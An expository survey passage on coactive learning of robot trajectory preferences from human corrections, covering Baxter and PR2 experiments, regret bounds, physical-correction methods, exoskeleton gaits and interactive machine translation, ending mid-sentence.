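A robot carrying a kitchen knife across a checkout counter can take many paths without hitting anything. Most path planners only avoid collisions, but the people at the counter also want the blade to stay well away from them. The robot should keep a full glass upright, move it smoothly and keep it away from electronic devices. It should move a heavy box around a carton of eggs, even if the straight path goes over the carton. These preferences depend on what the robot is carrying, what is nearby and who is using it, so a programmer can't write them all down before knowing where the robot will work.

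*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method on checkout tasks with Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Later that year, *Beyond Geometric Path Planning* (Jain, Sharma and Saxena) added household chores and a second robot, the PR2. The 2015 journal version, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, combined the two papers and added a proof of the regret bound.

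### The difficulty of demonstrating a path

Researchers usually taught robots motions through learning from demonstration, in which an expert shows the robot the best motion and the robot imitates it. They had taught helicopters to do aerobatics this way. The method is much harder to use with Baxter and the PR2, because each of their arms has seven degrees of freedom, meaning it can move in seven independent ways. The elbow can be in many different positions while the hand is in the same place, so a demonstrator has to specify the position of the whole arm at every moment and make the successive positions form a smooth motion.

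*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* defines an expert as anyone who can demonstrate the best trajectory, y*_t. Its method is for non-experts, who can only return a trajectory ȳ_t that is somewhat better than the robot's.

### Sampling and ranking trajectories

The context x_t is now the task together with the robot's surroundings, and the proposed object y_t is a trajectory, which is a sequence of arm positions called waypoints. The argmax step is difficult because there are so many possible trajectories. Even if each of the seven joints could take only ten positions, a single waypoint would have ten million possible arm positions.

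The robot therefore ranks only a sample of trajectories, which it gets from a standard planner called a rapidly exploring random tree. The planner starts a tree at the arm's current position. It repeatedly picks a random position and extends the nearest branch a short way towards it if nothing is in the way. Once a branch reaches the goal, the path along it from the start is a usable trajectory. Each run gives a different path, but many are nearly the same. To get more variety, the researchers added imaginary obstacles to the scene, some on waypoints from earlier paths, and varied how strongly the planner favoured the goal.

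The robot then scores each trajectory in the sample, sorts them and proposes the one at the top. The score has two parts:

w_O · φ_O(x, y) + w_E · φ_E(x, y)

The first part depends on the items the trajectory passes. The second depends on how the arm and the item in its hand move, and on their distance from nearby surfaces. Jain and colleagues call the algorithm that learns both sets of weights the *trajectory preference perceptron*.

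### The features

For φ_O, each item has a list of yes-or-no properties, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. For example, a laptop is fragile and electronic, while a glass table is only fragile. At each waypoint, the robot records four numbers for every item that is within a set distance of the arm or its load, or that lies underneath the load. Three are the distances to a collision along each axis, and the fourth is 1 if the item is underneath the load and 0 if it isn't.

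Each pair of properties, one of the carried item and one of the item it passes, has its own four weights, so the six properties above give 36 pairs and 144 weights. Carrying a liquid over electronics uses different weights from carrying electronics over a liquid. Because the weights belong to properties rather than particular items, a correction made with a glass of water and a laptop also affects how the robot carries a cup of coffee past a phone. An item with none of these properties has no effect on this part of the score.

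The published formula handles "underneath" better than "near". An item adds nothing to the score if it is beyond the set distance or right beside the path, at a distance of zero, so a weight on distance can't express the preference that farther is always better. The second part of the score includes distances from surrounding surfaces, but those features don't depend on what the items are.

The second part has 75 features:

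| Group | Number | What the features record |
|---|---|---|
| Arm position | 27 | The extreme positions of the elbow and wrist relative to the shoulder |
| Motion of the carried item | 28 | Its greatest tilt, and how much it sways or shakes |
| Distances | 20 | How close the carried item comes to nearby surfaces, the table and the goal |

The arm features let the robot learn to avoid contorted positions, which may be harmless at the time but can make the next step, such as pouring, impossible. Most of the features come in three copies, one for each third of the trajectory, because a robot putting down a vase may need to take more care at the end than at the start. To measure swaying, the researchers split the item's movement into slow and fast components, which distinguishes a steady lift from a tremor. A similar analysis of the item's height above the nearest surface distinguishes a mug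 that just clears the table's edge from one that rises early and comes down gently.

### Three ways to correct the robot

The robot's first proposals can be dangerous, so users normally watch them in a simulator before the arm moves. Users can then respond in three ways, and each response gives the algorithm a pair of trajectories.

The simplest form of feedback is *re-ranking*. The user watches the sampled trajectories in order of score and clicks on the first one, ȳ_t, that is better than the top-ranked trajectory, y_t. In one case, the robot ranked three paths for a carton of eggs, and the user chose the second because it kept the carton upright and close to the table.

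Re-ranking doesn't help when every trajectory in the list is bad and the robot has already ranked them correctly. On Baxter, the user can instead correct a waypoint by hand. Holding the robot's wrist switches on a mode in which the motors cancel the arm's weight, so a person can move it easily. Jain and colleagues call this kind of correction *zero-G* feedback. The original path is y_t, and the path through the corrected waypoint is ȳ_t. Zero-G feedback is also useful at the start of learning, and when a path is fine except for one small error. In one demonstration, a user stopped Baxter as it carried a knife close to a person, took the wrist, moved the knife away and turned it. This research used the corrected path only as the better of the two paths. Later researchers also had robots learn from pushes that people gave the arm while it was moving.

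The PR2 has no such mode, so its users drag the waypoint on a screen. This gives the same kind of pair, but users found arranging the joints this way harder than moving a real arm.

### An update worked through

Suppose a robot has to carry a glass of water past a laptop and has sampled three trajectories, each described by three features. The numbers in this example are invented. The first feature, the share of waypoints above the laptop, belongs to φ_O. The other two, the greatest tilt of the glass and the greatest height of the arm, belong to φ_E. The user dislikes having the glass above the laptop, dislikes tilting half as much and doesn't care about height, so the true weights are (−2, −1, 0).

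| Trajectory | Over laptop | Tilt | Height | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight across | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| B: around the laptop, glass tilted | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| C: around the laptop, glass upright, arm high | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

All weights start at zero, so the three trajectories tie, and the robot happens to list them in the order A, B, C. The user watches A, then B, and clicks on B because it is better than A. The update adds B's features and subtracts A's:

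w_O = −0.4 and w_E = (0.5, −0.1)

The robot has correctly learned to avoid the laptop, but it has also learned to tilt the glass, because the better trajectory happened to have more tilt. B now scores highest at 0.28, followed by C at −0.03 and A at −0.14.

In the second round the robot proposes B, and the user clicks on C. This update leaves w_O at −0.4 and changes w_E to (0, 0.5). C now has the highest score, 0.40, so the robot has found the best of the three trajectories after two corrections.

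The robot has found it partly for the wrong reason, though. The weight on tilt is zero, and the weight on height is now positive, although the user doesn't care about height. In another room with no laptop, the robot would choose a high path with a tilt of 0.7 and a height of 0.6 over a low one with a tilt of 0.1 and a height of 0.3. If the user corrects that choice too, w_E becomes (−0.6, 0.2), and the robot finally penalises tilting.

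Moving a waypoint can avoid this kind of side effect. If, in the first round, the user had edited trajectory A by moving the glass sideways, off the laptop, without changing its tilt or height, the two paths would have differed only in the first feature, and the update would have changed only that weight. A trajectory from a random sample usually differs from the proposed one in many features, and the update changes the weights of all of them.

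### The regret bound with sampled trajectories

Joining φ_O and φ_E into one feature vector, and w_O and w_E into one weight vector, turns the algorithm into the ordinary preference perceptron. The general theorem then gives the same bound on average regret as before, the average slack divided by α plus 2R‖w*‖/(α√T), where w* contains the true weights of both parts and R limits the length of the joined feature vector. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* also proves the version for feedback that is good only on average, which allows for users who sometimes move the arm clumsily. As before, the second term shrinks at the rate 1/√T and the bound does not depend on the number of features, but persistent slack keeps the bound from approaching zero. Jain and colleagues emphasize that the 1/√T rate is the same as for methods that receive the best trajectory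 every time.

The proof needs the proposed trajectory to score at least as high as the returned one under the current weights, which may not hold when the robot chooses from a sample. It does hold for re-ranking, because both trajectories come from the same sample and the robot proposed the one with the highest score. But a trajectory with a corrected waypoint is not in the sample and may score higher than anything in it. The published proof assumes the inequality in every round, so strictly it covers only re-ranking. The larger bound for search results with swapped neighbours also covers the other two kinds of feedback, as long as the corrected trajectories don't outscore the proposed ones by too much on average.

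The meaning of low regret also depends on whether y*_t is the best trajectory in the sample or the best one possible. If it is the best in the sample, regret can be low even when every sampled trajectory is poor. If it is the best possible, a user who can only re-rank a poor sample can't return a good one. The shortfall then enters the bound as slack, and further feedback doesn't remove it, because better weights don't produce better samples.

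The regret bound is too weak to explain how quickly the robots learned. Regret in a single round is at most 2R‖w*‖, and without slack the bound on average regret is lower than this only when T exceeds 1/α². Users gave about five corrections per task, so α would have to be above 0.45 for the bound to be informative. The fast learning was probably due more to features that suited the tasks well.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* also claims that the learned score function converges in theory to the user's own, but the theorem bounds only the regret, which doesn't show convergence.

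### Tests on rated trajectories

The tests covered 16 checkout tasks for Baxter and 35 household tasks for the PR2, in three groups. In the first, only the carried item mattered, as in pouring water or moving a flower vase. In the second, the surroundings mattered too, as when the robot carried water near a laptop or a metal box near a glass table. In the third, the robot handled something dangerous, such as a knife or hot coffee, near a person. Every test began after the robot had grasped the item.

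To measure progress, the researchers had experts rate 1,300 checkout trajectories and 2,100 household trajectories from 1 to 5. The learning algorithm never received these ratings. The measure was discounted cumulative gain, as in the click study, but normalized (nDCG) by comparing the robot's ranking with the best possible one. For the first k places it is

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best ranking), where DCG@k = Σ l_i / log₂(i + 1)

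and l_i is the rating of the trajectory in place i. For k = 1 this is simply the rating of the top trajectory divided by the highest rating available. If the robot proposes a trajectory rated 4 when there is one rated 5, nDCG@1 is 0.8. This is the natural measure for a robot that carries out its first choice unsupervised, while nDCG@3 suits one whose human supervisor looks at the first few.

Jain and colleagues compared the trajectory preference perceptron with three other methods. One was a planner that only avoided collisions, and another was a planner with some hand-written rules, such as keeping a glass upright. The third, MMP-online, adapted maximum margin planning, a method for learning from demonstrations, by treating each returned trajectory as the best one. The two learning methods, MMP-online and the perceptron, started each task with no earlier training. The table gives the average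 nDCG@1 over 20 rounds of feedback, with nDCG@3 in brackets.

| Method | Checkout (Baxter) | Household (PR2) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 0.40 (0.39) | 0.38 (0.40) |
| Hand-written rules | 0.57 (0.57) | 0.44 (0.48) |
| MMP-online | 0.45 (0.46) | 0.54 (0.55) |
| Trajectory preference perceptron | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.78) |

The perceptron had a large lead, which held in all three groups of tasks on both robots. The lead was largest for checkout tasks with a person nearby, where the perceptron scored 0.90, compared with 0.33 for the hand-written rules and 0.31 for avoiding collisions. Some preferences are hard to write as rules, and the researchers give the example of keeping heavy items from passing over fragile ones. But the first two methods couldn't use feedback, so the comparison with them shows mainly that feedback helps.

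MMP-online received feedback but wrongly treated each trajectory the user returned as the best one possible. In the example with the glass, it would be trained to rank B above every other trajectory after the first round, and C above every other after the second. It kept both examples and retrained on them, so contradictions accumulated as the user's answers improved. The researchers chose its main setting after the fact, which gave it some advantage. A ranking SVM trained on the pairs of proposed and returned trajectories, like the one Shivaswamy and Joachims had used on search data, would have avoided the contradiction and been a stronger baseline.

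Jain and colleagues also tested each group of features separately on the checkout tasks:

| Features used | nDCG@1 | nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of item properties | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Arm position | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Motion of the carried item | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Distances from surfaces | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| All of them | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Each group of features, used alone, did better than the hand-written rules. The group describing the motion of the carried item did nearly as well as all four together, which scored only 0.03 higher in nDCG@1. With only property pairs, the robot could learn to keep eggs near the table but might still carry them with jerks or a contorted arm. This test probably understates the value of the property pairs, because they are meant to transfer what the robot learns from one set of items to another, and here it learned every task from scratch.

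### New items and weaker feedback

The researchers tested this kind of transfer by training the robot on similar tasks and then giving it one it hadn't seen. The new task had a different item to carry (tomatoes instead of eggs, for instance), different surroundings, or both. In each case the trained robot started with better rankings than an untrained one, though changing both was harder than changing either. The untrained robot caught up within the 20 rounds of feedback, so earlier training saved users some corrections at the start but didn't lead to better trajectories in the end.

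The transfer tests also included Oracle-svm, a ranking SVM trained on experts' ratings of whole sets of trajectories, which is far more information than any user would supply. At first it ranked trajectories on new tasks better than the perceptron did, but the perceptron overtook it after about five rounds of feedback. Oracle-svm received no feedback on the new task, so this result shows that a few corrections on the task at hand can help more than many expert ratings from other tasks.

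Another test compared three kinds of user feedback. In the first version, the user clicked on the first trajectory that was better than the top one. In the second, the user watched the top five and picked the best. In the third, the user picked the best of five random trajectories, which imitated a robot that can't search for high-scoring ones. The first two versions needed fewer corrections to produce good rankings. Rankings in the third improved much more slowly, but were still improving towards the end of the test, after up to 30 rounds.

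### The user study

Five undergraduates with no connection to the research trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks of increasing difficulty. Two others trained the PR2 on ten household tasks. They gave feedback until they were satisfied with the robot's first choice, then rated their own trajectories and the other users' from 1 to 5. The table gives each user's averages per task.

| User | Re-rankings | Waypoint corrections | Minutes | Rating of own | Rating of others' |
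|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter 1 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Baxter 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Baxter 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Baxter 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Baxter 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| PR2 1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | – | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| PR2 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | – | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Users who had never programmed Baxter's preferences needed about three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and five and a half minutes to teach the robot a task. The first user was the strictest and had some early trouble with the system. In one household task, the robot at first carried a bowl of water over a person, but it went around them after six pieces of feedback. These encouraging figures are the best evidence in this research that the method is practical.

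Users re-ranked trajectories more often than they moved waypoints, so Jain and colleagues conjecture that re-ranking is easier. Users relied more on waypoints as the tasks got harder, probably because the sampled trajectories were less likely to include a good one. This limit on the argmax step also weakens the regret bound. Users got around it by moving waypoints to build a trajectory that the planner hadn't found.

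The ratings are harder to interpret. The Baxter users gave their own trajectories an average of 3.8, which is decent but not excellent given that they had trained the robot until they were satisfied. They gave the other users' trajectories 3.6. Two of the five preferred what others had taught the robot, and neither PR2 user preferred their own. The researchers report that the two ratings differed by 0.6 on average, and conclude that preferences varied only marginally between users. But that figure ignores the direction of the difference, and with so few people much of it may be noise. The ratings provide little evidence that a robot trained by one person suits that person better than one trained by someone else. That would help a shop that wants to train one robot for everybody, but it weakens the case for learning each user's preferences.

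The main argument for coactive learning on robot arms is that people find it easier to improve a trajectory than to demonstrate the best one. The study didn't compare the two, because none of its users demonstrated a trajectory. The argument is plausible, since demonstrating on such arms was already known to be difficult, but measuring how much time or effort corrections save would have required a second group of users who gave demonstrations. The PR2 users were also not quite the non-experts the method is meant for, because the researchers had to choose people who already knew the software for editing waypoints.

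The robots also depended on a lot of expert preparation. The researchers designed every feature by hand and gave the robot complete knowledge of its surroundings, including which items were fragile or electronic. They suggest that a vision system could supply those labels, but a robot that mistook a laptop for a tray would apply the wrong weights even if it had learned all of its weights well.

### Labels from web users

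Correcting a robot's trajectory takes minutes per task and usually requires a robot, so it is difficult to collect corrections from thousands of rooms. *PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014) instead had web users watch short videos, mostly under 15 seconds, of a simulated PR2 moving among people in bedrooms and living rooms, and mark parts of each video as good, neutral or bad. The videos covered 2,500 trajectories in 122 rooms. This isn't coactive learning, because nobody returns a better trajectory, and the researchers replaced the perceptron with a statistical model of 30 parameters. Users didn't give reasons for their labels, so the model also has to estimate which activity the robot disturbed, such as watching television or talking to someone. When it had to pick the better of two trajectories in a type of room it hadn't trained on, it was wrong 27% of the time for bedrooms and 17%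 for living rooms, compared with 33% and 34% for the trajectory preference perceptron. A hand-written count of how often the robot disturbed someone was wrong 30% and 23% of the time. The new model's advantage over the perceptron is convincing only for living rooms, where it is large compared with the standard errors of about 5 points. The perceptron had also trained on fewer rooms, so the comparison favours collecting many easy labels over a few corrections, but doesn't settle which algorithm is better. From the same kind of labels for a robot arm with a knife, the model learned that people want the blade to point away from them and stay far from their faces.

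## Corrections to other robots, 2014–2026

Scientists who send robots to sample lakes and oceans can usually improve a proposed route, but they can't easily find the best one. Somers and Hollinger adapted the preference perceptron to this task in *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*. In their simulations, each route had two features, its total risk and the total value of the data collected. The system proposed a route, the expert moved one of its points, and the system updated its weights using the difference in features between the two routes.

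Most changes to nearly right routes were mistakes, as with clicks on a correct ranking, and a single bad edit could make the weights much less accurate even late in a trial. Somers and Hollinger therefore kept all the earlier weights, fitted a bell curve to the history of each one and used the curve's centre as the new weight. In 20 trials of 16 edits for each method, the learned weights stayed closer to the target weights than the perceptron's did. However, the expert had an easier task than a working scientist would, because the map on the screen already combined risk and value in the target proportions.

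They then tested the method in a Californian reservoir, where the robot planned routes that balanced depth and temperature much as a person's routes did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because deeper water there was also colder, so quite different weights could have led to similar routes.

### Turning a push into a trajectory

People who work next to a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. Most arms at the time treated a push as a disturbance. They gave way, then returned to their planned path when the person let go, as if a spring tied them to it. Someone who wanted a mug carried lower had to keep pushing until the arm reached the table.

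Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what they want. But a push is only a force at one moment, and the perceptron needs a whole trajectory ȳ_t to compare with the planned one. They construct it by bending the plan:

ȳ_t = y_t + μA⁻¹U_t

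y_t is the list of planned arm positions, and U_t contains the push at the current moment and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far the plan bends, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push over the neighbouring waypoints while the start and goal stay in place. Suppose the plan has five evenly spaced waypoints and a push moves the middle one 10 cm to the side. With one common choice of A, its two neighbours move 5 cm. Without spreading, only the middle waypoint would move, as in the corrections that trained Baxter.

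The robot compares the features of the two trajectories, updates its weights and plans a new trajectory while the arm is still moving. A single task can therefore contain many rounds of learning. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the journal version, tested in simulation whether bending the plan would have been enough without learning. The robot that learned kept a cup of coffee away from a laptop on its own after four corrections. A robot that only followed the bent plan needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

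The bent trajectory is a guess at what the person wants, and a bad guess counts as slack, like a badly inferred ranking.

### A Bayesian route to the same update

Bajcsy and colleagues described the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process* rather than starting from the perceptron. In this kind of decision problem, part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's true weights, w*. Solving such a problem exactly takes far too long for a moving arm, so they made several approximations. The robot keeps one best guess at the weights. It plans as if it were about to learn the true weights, so it never makes a move just to see how the person reacts.

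They assume that a person with weights w would choose the trajectory ȳ_t with probability proportional to

exp(w · φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − λ‖ȳ_t − y_t‖²)

Better trajectories are more likely, and trajectories far from the plan are less likely because they take more effort. The number λ sets how much effort matters. An exact probability would require a sum over every possible trajectory. An approximation around the planned one gives

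P(ȳ_t | y_t, w) ≈ exp(w · Δ_t − λ‖ȳ_t − y_t‖²)

where Δ_t is again the returned trajectory's features minus the proposed one's. The effort term doesn't depend on w, so it plays no part in choosing the weights. Before any correction, the robot's belief about the weights is a bell curve with variance c around its starting weights w_1. The most probable weights after t corrections are those that maximize

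w · (Δ_1 + … + Δ_t) − ‖w − w_1‖²/(2c)

Setting the gradient to zero gives

w_{t+1} = w_1 + c(Δ_1 + … + Δ_t) = w_t + cΔ_t

With w_1 = 0, this is the preference perceptron with step size c. But the robot starts with a plan, so its initial weights aren't zero and the step size matters. With a small c, the weights move slowly from their starting values.

The approximation is crude. If a correction fits the weights w at all, it fits 10w even better, so only the initial belief stops the most probable weights from growing without limit.

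The coactive proof applies regardless of how the person arrived at ȳ_t. It measures the quality of the feedback through α and the slack, and bounds the regret in the worst case. The Bayesian derivation assumes a particular kind of human error and treats corrections as independent given the weights. It identifies the most probable weights under those assumptions, but Bajcsy and colleagues prove no bound on regret. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) rejects the independence assumption because people often need several connected corrections to fix one intricate motion.

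Since the update is the same, the coactive bound would still hold if the planner always found the highest-scoring trajectory. Starting from the wrong weights would add at most 2‖w*‖‖w_1‖/(cαT) to the average regret, an amount that soon becomes negligible. But the planner searches only locally, so it may miss the highest-scoring trajectory. The advantage of the Bayesian approach is that changing the model of the person changes the update, and later researchers used this to deal with misleading pushes.

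### The first user study

Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. The three tasks were to keep the cup upright, keep it close to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with an ordinary one that returned to its plan after a push. The researchers chose the right trajectory for each task and showed it to the participants beforehand.

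With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and pushed for less time, and the arm came closer to the right trajectory (p < 0.0001 for all three). The participants also rated both robots on a scale from 1 to 7, on which higher is better:

| What the participants rated | Ordinary robot | Learning robot |
|---|---|---|
| How well it understood the task | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| How little correction it needed | 1.25 | 5.10 |
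| How well it collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| How easy its responses were to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| How unsurprising its responses were | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences in the last two rows are not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

These large effects are good evidence that a robot should remember why people push it. They are weaker evidence for this particular update, because the ordinary robot couldn't learn at all and each task had only one unknown weight. The participants were also teaching the robot the researchers' preferences, so the study didn't test whether people could teach it their own.

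### Mixing corrections with other feedback

A push or an edited path isn't always the easiest thing for a person to give. Schmittle and colleagues proposed a general recipe, or *meta-algorithm*, that accepts other kinds of feedback too. The designer turns each piece of feedback into a loss for every action the robot could have taken, replaces this loss with a convex function of the weights that is never smaller, and minimizes the result with any standard online algorithm. The cumulative regret then grows no faster than √T/α under three conditions:

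- The best action according to the feedback closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the teacher's favourite.
- The constructed loss penalizes the robot's action at least as much as the teacher's true loss does, when each compares that action with the one the feedback favours.
- Some choice of weights has a total convex loss of zero, or at most of order √T.

The last condition fails for 1 − w · Δ_t, the loss that gives the coactive update. The robot's proposal always scores at least as high as the returned object under the weights the robot uses, so this loss is never below 1 and its total is at least T. The coactive update therefore still needs its original proof.

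Schmittle and colleagues tested the recipe on a simulated toy racecar that drove through three homes, choosing among 64 short paths at each step. The teachers were programs that returned the desired path, picked the better of two paths, or gave rough instructions such as avoiding doors. The car learned from all three kinds of feedback, and consistently needed the fewest corrections when the teacher returned a path. In two of the homes the car stopped improving too early because the teacher let smaller errors pass. A stricter teacher produced better driving but had to make more corrections. All the tests used a different convex loss from the one that gives the coactive update, so they support the recipe and the use of returned objects as feedback, but not the perceptron.

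Coactive feedback has also helped tune the gaits of exoskeletons, wearable robots that can move a person's legs. A wearer can say which of two gaits feels better and may also be able to suggest an improvement, such as a longer step. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) introduced CoSpar, an algorithm that combines such suggestions with pairwise comparisons. In a user study with Atalante, an exoskeleton for walking without crutches, CoSpar narrowed a library of precomputed gaits to small regions that each user preferred.

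The comparisons only cover gaits that the wearer has already tried, and the suggestions fill that gap. The preference perceptron would be a poor fit here if step length were a feature, because a utility that is linear in step length is always highest at the longest or shortest step, while the most comfortable step is probably in between.

In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to many gait settings at once. Their algorithm, LineCoSpar, explores one line through the space of settings at a time instead of searching every combination. It needed few trials in simulation and with people. They found that the gaits people preferred were linked to physical measures of how dynamic the walking was, but that utility functions differed between users.

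### Pushes that change too much

All the methods that learn from pushes can learn from changes the person didn't intend. Someone who pushes a robot arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup. The full update changes the weights for both distance and tilt, and the person then has to undo the change to the tilt weight.

Losey and colleagues' remedy, first published in 2018, assumes that a person means to correct only one feature at a time. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. If a push changes the height feature by −0.4 and the tilt feature by 0.1, the robot updates the weight on height and leaves the weight on tilt unchanged. The person can still correct the tilt a moment later. The features must be on comparable scales, because rescaling one could change which feature counts as having changed most.

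The one-feature rule also loses the coactive guarantee. The argmax step ensures that the whole feature difference doesn't raise the score under the current weights, but a single component of it can. With weights (1, 2) and a difference of (0.4, −0.3), the whole difference lowers the score by 0.2. The one-feature rule keeps only the 0.4, which raises the score by 0.4.

In simulations with a perfectly accurate person, the two rules behaved identically. When the simulated person tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their own body, the full update needed corrections at an average of 5.24 moments per task, and the one-feature rule needed them at 3.56.

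The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants taught the arm two tasks, one with only the height weight wrong and one with both the height and tilt weights wrong. When both were wrong, the one-feature rule ended with weights significantly closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it kept the tilt closer to ideal than the full update did but learned the height less accurately. With the one-feature rule, participants also less often taught the robot the opposite of what they meant, and they reported less need to undo things. But they spent no less time or force, and the regret of the motions the arm made did not differ significantly overall. The researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using, and this may have influenced their pushes and ratings.

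### Corrections that no known feature explains

Updating one feature doesn't help if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose a robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people. Someone pushes it away from their body, and the push happens to lower the arm a little. With either update rule, the robot would then learn to stay close to the table.

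Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, detect such cases by checking whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change in the known features. Someone who wants the arm lower pushes it down, so a push that is mostly sideways was probably for something else. The robot calculates the smallest push, u_min, that would have changed the known features in the same way as the actual push u. It then estimates how purposeful the push was:

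β̂ = k/(2(‖u‖² − ‖u_min‖²))

Here k is 7, because the push has one component for each of the arm's seven joints. Suppose ‖u‖² is 10. If ‖u_min‖² is 9, little of the effort was wasted and β̂ is 3.5. If it is 2, most of the effort had no effect on the known features and β̂ is about 0.44. The robot uses recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to convert β̂ into a probability that the correction concerns something on its list. It makes the full update if the correction is certainly relevant, no update if it is certainly irrelevant, and a partial update otherwise.

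In a study with 12 people, half of the tasks involved a feature that the robot lacked. On those tasks, the new method had significantly lower regret than the full update (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unintended learning. On the other tasks there was no significant difference, although a small loss could have gone unnoticed with so few people. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extended the idea to demonstrations of whole motions.

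The test can miss a problem when the unknown feature lines up with a known one. If the person pushes the arm straight down to keep it away from a shelf that the robot has no feature for, the push looks like a perfectly efficient request to move closer to the table. Even when the test works, the robot only avoids learning something wrong, and it still doesn't do what the person wanted.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues let the person teach the robot the missing feature. This is similar in purpose to coactive critiquing, but the person explains by moving the robot's arm instead of using words. To teach a robot to avoid laptops, the person starts with the arm over the laptop and guides it away. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls steadily along several such *feature traces*, and the robot adds it to its list of features. *Inducing Structure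 in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a version in which the robot asks for traces when it detects that its list is incomplete.

The coactive update can then work on the longer list of features, as in one method tested in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). Utility is still a weighted sum, but one of its features is now the output of a neural network. The regret bound covers only the rounds after the list stops changing, and only if the network has learned the right feature. Teaching a feature also takes more work than pushing the robot. In those tests, a simulated person gave ten traces for every missing feature before making any corrections.

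### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Some preferences are hard to convey by moving the robot. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the edge of the table, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person rearrange a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop out of the way, the correction must concern the laptop.

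In Ngui and colleagues' system, the person improves the context and leaves the trajectory unchanged, whereas in coactive learning the user improves the object for a fixed context. This breaks the regret proof, because the robot chose the highest-scoring trajectory for the original scene, and that same trajectory can score higher in the new one. Ngui and colleagues offer no guarantee of their own. They use a neural network to learn a single nonlinear feature and leave how to weight it to later research.

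They compared three designs with an older method, feature-expansive learning. The relational design receives ready-made measurements between the robot's hand and each object, while the two graph designs infer the relations between objects. In the most informative test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the methods learned only from the robot's movements, none identified the laptop as the object to avoid. When they learned from edits that moved the laptop away, the relational design learned a feature close to the true one. The graph designs treated too large an area as forbidden, and feature-expansive learning couldn't connect the feature with the laptop.

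The graph designs did better on a preference that depended on what the robot was carrying. The robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one, and the graph designs made almost no error with the closed cup. This test used robot movements and extra examples that showed no preference, so it gives no evidence about scene edits.

The researchers made all the traces themselves, so the results show what a careful teacher could achieve. A less careful teacher might reintroduce the ambiguity, since moving a laptop away from the robot may also move it closer to a cup. Ngui and colleagues plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

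Another approach is for the robot to say what it is unsure about. In the user study designed for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot either shows a motion based on what it has learned so far or names the uncertain feature in plain language, and then asks for demonstrations. The study measures how well a utility function learned from those demonstrations recovers the true one. Naming the feature could spare people from guessing what the robot has misunderstood, but the robot can name only features it already has. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues still list it as a challenge for an agent to recognize when it cannot represent what a person is trying to teach.

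## Learning from edits to text, 2015–2026

Shivaswamy and Joachims had used corrected machine translations as an example of coactive feedback but tested their algorithms only on search and films. In *Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen (2015) asked how much effort people should put into correcting a translation. Full corrections require a professional translator, so light ones would be preferable if the system could learn nearly as much from them. *A Coactive Learning View of Online Structured Prediction in Statistical Machine Translation*, published the same year, gives the fuller analysis.

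### Translations with hidden steps

The systems they studied split a sentence into phrases, translate each phrase and put the results in order. One set of these choices is a *derivation*, written h, and several derivations can produce the same translation. The system scores each derivation with 14 features, such as the probability of each phrase translation and the fluency of the resulting English. Because the features belong to derivations, a corrected text has none until the system finds a derivation that produces it.

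The system proposes the text and derivation with the highest joint score. When the user returns ȳ_t, the system picks the derivation h̄_t that scores highest for that text under the current weights, then makes the update

w_{t+1} = w_t + s_t (φ(x_t, ȳ_t, h̄_t) − φ(x_t, y_t, h_t))

With the scale s_t set to 1, this is the preference perceptron's update. Sokolov and colleagues also tried setting s_t to the distance between the two feature vectors, so that bigger corrections count for more. The usual proof gives

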